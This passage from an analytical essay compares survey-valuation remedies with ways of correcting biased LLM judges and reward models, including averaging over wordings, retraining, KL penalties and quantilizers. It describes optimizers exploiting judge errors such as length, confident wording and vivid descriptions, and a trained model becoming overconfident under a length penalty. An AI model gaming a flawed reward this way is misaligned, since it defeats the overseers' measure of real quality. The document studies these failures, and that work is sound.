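The same reasoning applies to rewording. If two descriptions leave the outcome exactly the same, an adviser who recommends a plan under one and rejects it under the other has made at least one mistake, whatever the client wants. The argument covers verdicts that reverse when "yes" and "no" swap places or when the options change order, though it doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

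It is less clear whether the gap between buying and selling prices is an error. Hanemann showed in 1991 that consistent preferences can produce a large gap for public goods, because a household may be unable to buy a substitute. Someone might demand a large sum to give up an irreplaceable lake but be able to pay only a modest sum to get it. An adviser could reasonably report both figures.

The adviser argument also doesn't determine how steeply value should rise with scale. An adviser would pass every dominance test whether they valued the three bird rescues at $80, $81 and $82 or at $80, $800 and $8,000. But an optimizer using the first set of values would give up birds for other goods far more readily.

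Asking about several quantities together doesn't reveal the right slope either. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people priced small and large amounts of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The price difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both amounts as when different people priced each. The researchers who ran it suspected that people respond to where a quantity falls within the range they see, and hardly at all to how wide that range is. The steeper answers may be better, but the comparison alone can't show that they are steep enough.

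How steeply value should rise with the number of birds saved depends on why the birds matter. If the aim is to keep a species healthy, losing 2% of its population may be little worse than losing a tiny fraction of 1%, and flat values are reasonable. If each bird's suffering matters in itself, saving a hundred times as many birds should count for about a hundred times as much. The survey had no question about which reason people had in mind, and we also can't tell which reason applies when a judge model only labels a rescue "good".

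## Whether survey remedies work for model judgments

Survey researchers looked for ways of asking questions that would bring stated values closer to what people really pay, without first agreeing on which distortions are errors. Some of these remedies work only if the respondent has money to lose, which a judge model doesn't. But a developer can do things that no survey researcher can, such as asking the same respondent one question in fifty wordings.

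### The NOAA panel's rules

The panel that reported in 1993 wanted face-to-face interviews, thorough pretesting and a cautious design that would underestimate a value rather than overestimate it. The main question should be a referendum vote, and before it interviewers should remind people that they could spend the money on other things and that similar, undamaged places existed. The panel also required a scope test, and would consider a survey unreliable if its answers varied too little with the scale of the damage.

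Experiments on the referendum format have had mixed results. In 1997 Ronald Cummings and colleagues had groups vote on paying a small sum towards a public good. When the payment was hypothetical, 45% voted yes, compared with 27% when it was real. But in 2006 Robert Johnston compared survey votes on a water supply for a Rhode Island village with a binding vote on the same plan, and found no significant difference.

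The main argument for yes-or-no votes is that a compulsory payment gives people a reason to vote truthfully, which doesn't apply to a model judge that pays nothing. The format also exposes the judge to a bias toward yes or no, which Alexander and Kling plan to test for by swapping the order of the options.

Budget reminders did little even for people in a 1994 study by John Loomis and colleagues, making no significant difference to what respondents would pay to protect forests from fire. A model acting as a judge has no budget of its own, though it can consider someone else's, as the newest models did when they advised a household with a stated income. Barnett's judge would have no household to advise. The nearest equivalent to a budget reminder might be to give it a fixed sum to divide among outcomes, so that more for one means less for the others.

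The scope test carries over to models, as the water-quality study showed, though a judge can pass it with values that barely rise.

In 2017 Johnston and eleven co-authors published newer guidance with 23 recommendations. It also covers choice experiments and puts more weight than the NOAA panel did on whether respondents believe their answers matter. Like the panel, Johnston and his co-authors advise researchers to find out in advance how people understand the questions. A developer can do something similar by having the judge write out what it assumes about an outcome before scoring it. This might have revealed whether models read the options in *Utility Engineering* as pieces of news or as choices.

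### Warnings, certainty and consequences

Haghani and colleagues found 56 papers that tested remedies for hypothetical bias in choice experiments, and concluded that the remedies generally work, with some variation. However, some papers only compared two hypothetical versions of a survey with each other. Without real payments to compare against, lower values after a remedy don't show that the answers became more accurate.

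The best-known remedy is a cheap-talk script, which warns people about the bias before they answer. Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced it in 1999. They told people that 38% of voters in earlier groups had said yes when payment was hypothetical and 27% when it was real. They then discussed why and asked people to vote as if they would have to pay. People who heard the script voted much as others did when the money was real. In 2001, however, John List found that a script removed the bias from sports card bids by ordinary collectors but not by professional dealers.

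The closest test on models had a much worse result. Bini and colleagues first told twelve models to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4%. On three questions about risk, they then added a summary of the errors that Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 and told the models to avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and typical human answers rose by about 20%. Giving the models a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help either.

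Bini and colleagues attribute the result to information overload. The summary may also have led the models to imitate the behaviour it described, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Newer models might handle the warning better. Even if a script did lower a model's values, the model might only be following a hint, in which case the new values would depend on how large a gap the developer chose to mention.

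Another remedy is to ask people how certain they are and count uncertain yes answers as no. In a 1997 study of donations to remove roads near the Grand Canyon, Patricia Champ and colleagues brought hypothetical donations close to real ones by counting only people who rated their certainty at 10 out of 10. In a later study of wind power, the cutoff that worked was 8. Researchers found these cutoffs by comparing the answers with real payments, which a developer can't collect from a model judge.

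A model's certainty carries some information. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, models were less likely to give the typical human answer when they reported more than 90% confidence. Wording also affects a model's verdict most when the model is nearly undecided, so discarding uncertain verdicts would remove many that depend on wording. But it might also remove most verdicts on unfamiliar outcomes, and it would keep any confident errors.

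Consequentiality scripts tell people that policymakers will use their answers. In a 2014 experiment, Carson, Groves and List varied the chance that a vote would be binding. Any chance above zero produced about the same share of yes votes as a vote that was certain to count, while hypothetical votes gave a different result. This remedy works only if respondents care about the result, so we have little reason to expect it to make a model judge more accurate. When Gupta and colleagues told model judges about consequences, the judges became slightly more lenient.

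The last survey remedy divides stated values by a calibration factor, the ratio of hypothetical to real payments. In 1994 NOAA proposed halving survey values unless researchers could justify a different factor. But List and Jason Shogren found in 1998 that the right factor depended on the good and the setting. So a single factor can't correct the judgments of a model that overvalues some goods more than others.

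Without real payments to calibrate a judge against, a developer would have to use human survey answers, which have their own hypothetical bias. In Alexander and Kling's study, Claude Sonnet 5's values for the nine water policies were 2.8 to 5.6 times those of the surveyed households. Dividing them all by 4 would leave values ranging from 30% too low to 41% too high by the households' standard. GPT-5.6 Terra's ratios varied more, from 3.6 to 8.4.

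### Remedies that only models allow

A developer can ask a question in *m* wordings and average the answers. If each wording adds an independent error with variance *s*², and all the wordings share an error *c*, the average squared error is

*c*² + *s*²/*m*

so averaging removes only the part that varies between wordings. That part can be large. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the hotel rooms, the implied value of a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o and fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it changed only from HK$264 to HK$241. Paraphrasing the question also affected Gemini least and Llama most. But even after averaging over both orders, all three models valued the view less than human guests did and the hotel club more.

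Averaging also makes it harder for an optimizer to exploit wording. Suppose a separate program rewrites every description in 16 ways and the judge's scores for the rewrites are averaged. If the errors are independent, an optimizer that tries 1,000 descriptions gains 0.81*s* from wording instead of 3.24*s*. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because rewrites of a vivid description are likely to keep its vivid details. The developer also has to decide which details a rewrite may drop, and that decision can change the verdict.

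Another option is to let the judge reason before it answers. Mazeika reported that this brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one. In two experiments in *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also showed less bias from their own preferences when they reasoned for longer.

Other results on reasoning are less encouraging. In Alexander and Kling's study, reasoning more than doubled the highest tax that two models thought a household should pay. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on 30 questions that test for cognitive biases, and found that the reasoning model wasn't less biased in any of the four model families. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that explaining their reasoning first gave four small models a stronger bias towards one position, and reversed the direction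 of the bias in one of them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the context in which Qwen3-30B was used shifted its exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47 with reasoning and 1.36 without.

Reasoning can also make a bias harder to notice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that reasoning strengthened models' preferences in direct comparisons but made those preferences vary less across wordings. A developer who tested the judge only for consistency would see an improvement and could miss the bias.

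Reasoning may help most when a model can apply a principle it already accepts, such as counting lives equally regardless of nationality. It may help less with valuing a clean river, because no similar principle determines what the river is worth.

A developer can also force the scores to obey rules. To enforce scope, one can look for the adjusted values *u* that stay closest to the judge's scores *J*:

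minimise Σ(*u*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ)², with *u*ᵢ ≥ *u*ⱼ whenever option *i* includes everything good in option *j*

For the bird survey, this adjustment changes $80, $78 and $88 to $79, $79 and $88. If the true values obey the rule, the adjustment can't increase the total squared error. The reader who re-ran the code from *Utility Engineering* suggested a similar rule after noticing that the fitted value for $10 was higher than the one for $10,000. Mazeika replied that such reversals often disappear when researchers compare every pair.

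This rule corrects the order, but the values still barely rise with the number of birds. A developer could also require an elasticity of at least 0.5, which would make 200,000 birds worth at least ten times as much as 2,000. But then the developer would be choosing how much the number of birds matters instead of taking it from the model's judgments. The rule also doesn't apply to trade-offs between birds and malaria cures, because neither option contains the other.

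Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the error in the average of *m* judges has variance

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges still leaves 60% of the variance of a single judge's error, and no number of judges can remove more than half. The five judges in Yue and Vance's experiment, for example, mostly had the same doubts.

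Retraining the judge is a more direct remedy. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 biases, including preferences for confident wording, citations and agreement with the user. The researchers created worse answers with these features and trained judges to prefer the better answers anyway. This reduced the biases while mostly preserving the judges' general accuracy. To do the same for outcomes, a developer would need pairs for which the better outcome is known. Some pairs qualify because one outcome dominates the other, such as rescuing more birds at no extra cost, but few hard cases do.

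### Why a repaired judge can still fail

Testing a judge on the same questions before and after a repair can't show that the repair worked, as Lamparth and colleagues proved. They consider repairs that subtract one known bias from a reward model's score, for example

new score = old score − *g* × length

where *g* is the weight that the old score gives to length on a test set. The new score gives length no weight on that test set, so it is bound to pass. But among the answers that the optimizer finds, the score may still depend on length, and another bias may be easier to exploit.

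The proof uses four cases with the same test set, scores and true values. They differ only in the model that training starts from, which affects what answers the optimizer can easily reach. In the first case, the repair works. In the second, quality improves but another bias grows. In the third, another bias grows and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, no other bias grows but quality falls. Anything computed from the test set is identical in all four cases.

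They also showed the problem in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B to get high scores from a reward model, minus a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage. The penalty probably discouraged the model from expressing doubt, because doing so takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

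A published correction for length cut the average correlation between score and length, measured across all answers, from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models gave lower scores to longer answers after the correction. A system that used one of those four to pick the best answer to a question would therefore still be biased by length, in favour of shorter answers.

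Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer who measures both true quality and the other biases can distinguish the four cases by comparing the optimizer's output with and without the repair. They recommend using at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery of the user. The test can detect only the biases the developer measures. None of the 30 published repairs the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

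The same could happen with scope neglect. If a developer made a judge respond more strongly to the number of birds, an optimizer might find plans that save more birds, or it might exploit another weakness in the judge, such as a bias toward vivid descriptions. People could catch many tricks of wording by reading the winning plans before anyone carried them out. But the proposed test also requires the plans' true value, which nobody knows.

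### Limiting the optimizer

The remaining remedies accept that the judge is flawed and restrict how hard the optimizer can push. A common one in training is to penalise the optimized system for moving away from a reference system that developers already trust. Training then maximises

average *J* − *β* × *D*

where *D* measures how far the system's choices have moved and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each outcome is proportional to its probability under the reference system multiplied by exp(*J*/*β*). If true values and errors follow independent bell curves, and the true values have variance *t*², the average true value rises by *t*²/*β*. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the real gain.

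When errors are this well-behaved, true value would keep rising without the penalty, so the penalty lowers it without preventing a collapse. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may fail to prevent a collapse. Suppose the reference system picks an outcome one time in a million, and the judge overrates that outcome by 10,000. If the optimized system picks it one time in a thousand, its average score rises by about 10, but *D* is only about 0.006. Lamparth and colleagues' training runs included a penalty of this kind, and it didn't stop the model from becoming overconfident.

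Jessica Taylor proposed another limit in 2016, which she called a quantilizer. It ranks the options that a trusted system might propose and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely the trusted system is to propose each one. For any kind of harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted system

If the trusted system would cause a disaster once in a million choices, picking from its top 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000.

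Whether a random pick from the top-scoring options does better than the highest-scoring one depends on the judge's errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, where true values and errors varied equally, the highest-scoring option had an average true value of 2.29. A random pick from the top ten averages about 1.9, or about 0.4 less. The random pick does better in the other earlier example, where the judge hugely overrates one option in 1,000 and the highest-scoring of 10,000 is no better than average. A random pick from the top 1% then averages about 2.4, because only about a tenth of those options are overrated. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how good the trusted system is, and a quantilizer can't choose a plan that the trusted system would never propose.

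Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was to shrink each score, *J*, towards a prior estimate, *m*, the value one would expect before seeing the score. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted score is the average true value at that score, *m* + (*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)) × (*J* − *m*), where *t* is the typical spread of true values around *m* and *s* is again the typical error. If *m*, *t* and *s* are the same for every option, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so a planner who must pick one of the options makes the same choice. But shrinking can stop the planner from acting when doing nothing would be better.

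Shrinking can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose *m* is 0 and *t* is 1. An unfamiliar plan scores 4 with a typical error of 2, and a familiar plan scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5. Their adjusted scores are 0.8 and 1.6, so the planner picks the familiar one. If the developer overestimated the first error and it was really 0.5, the unfamiliar plan would be worth 3.2 on average, 1.6 more than the familiar one. A developer can measure the noise in a judge's scores by repeating the question, but has to guess the size of the judge's bias on outcomes that nobody has experienced.
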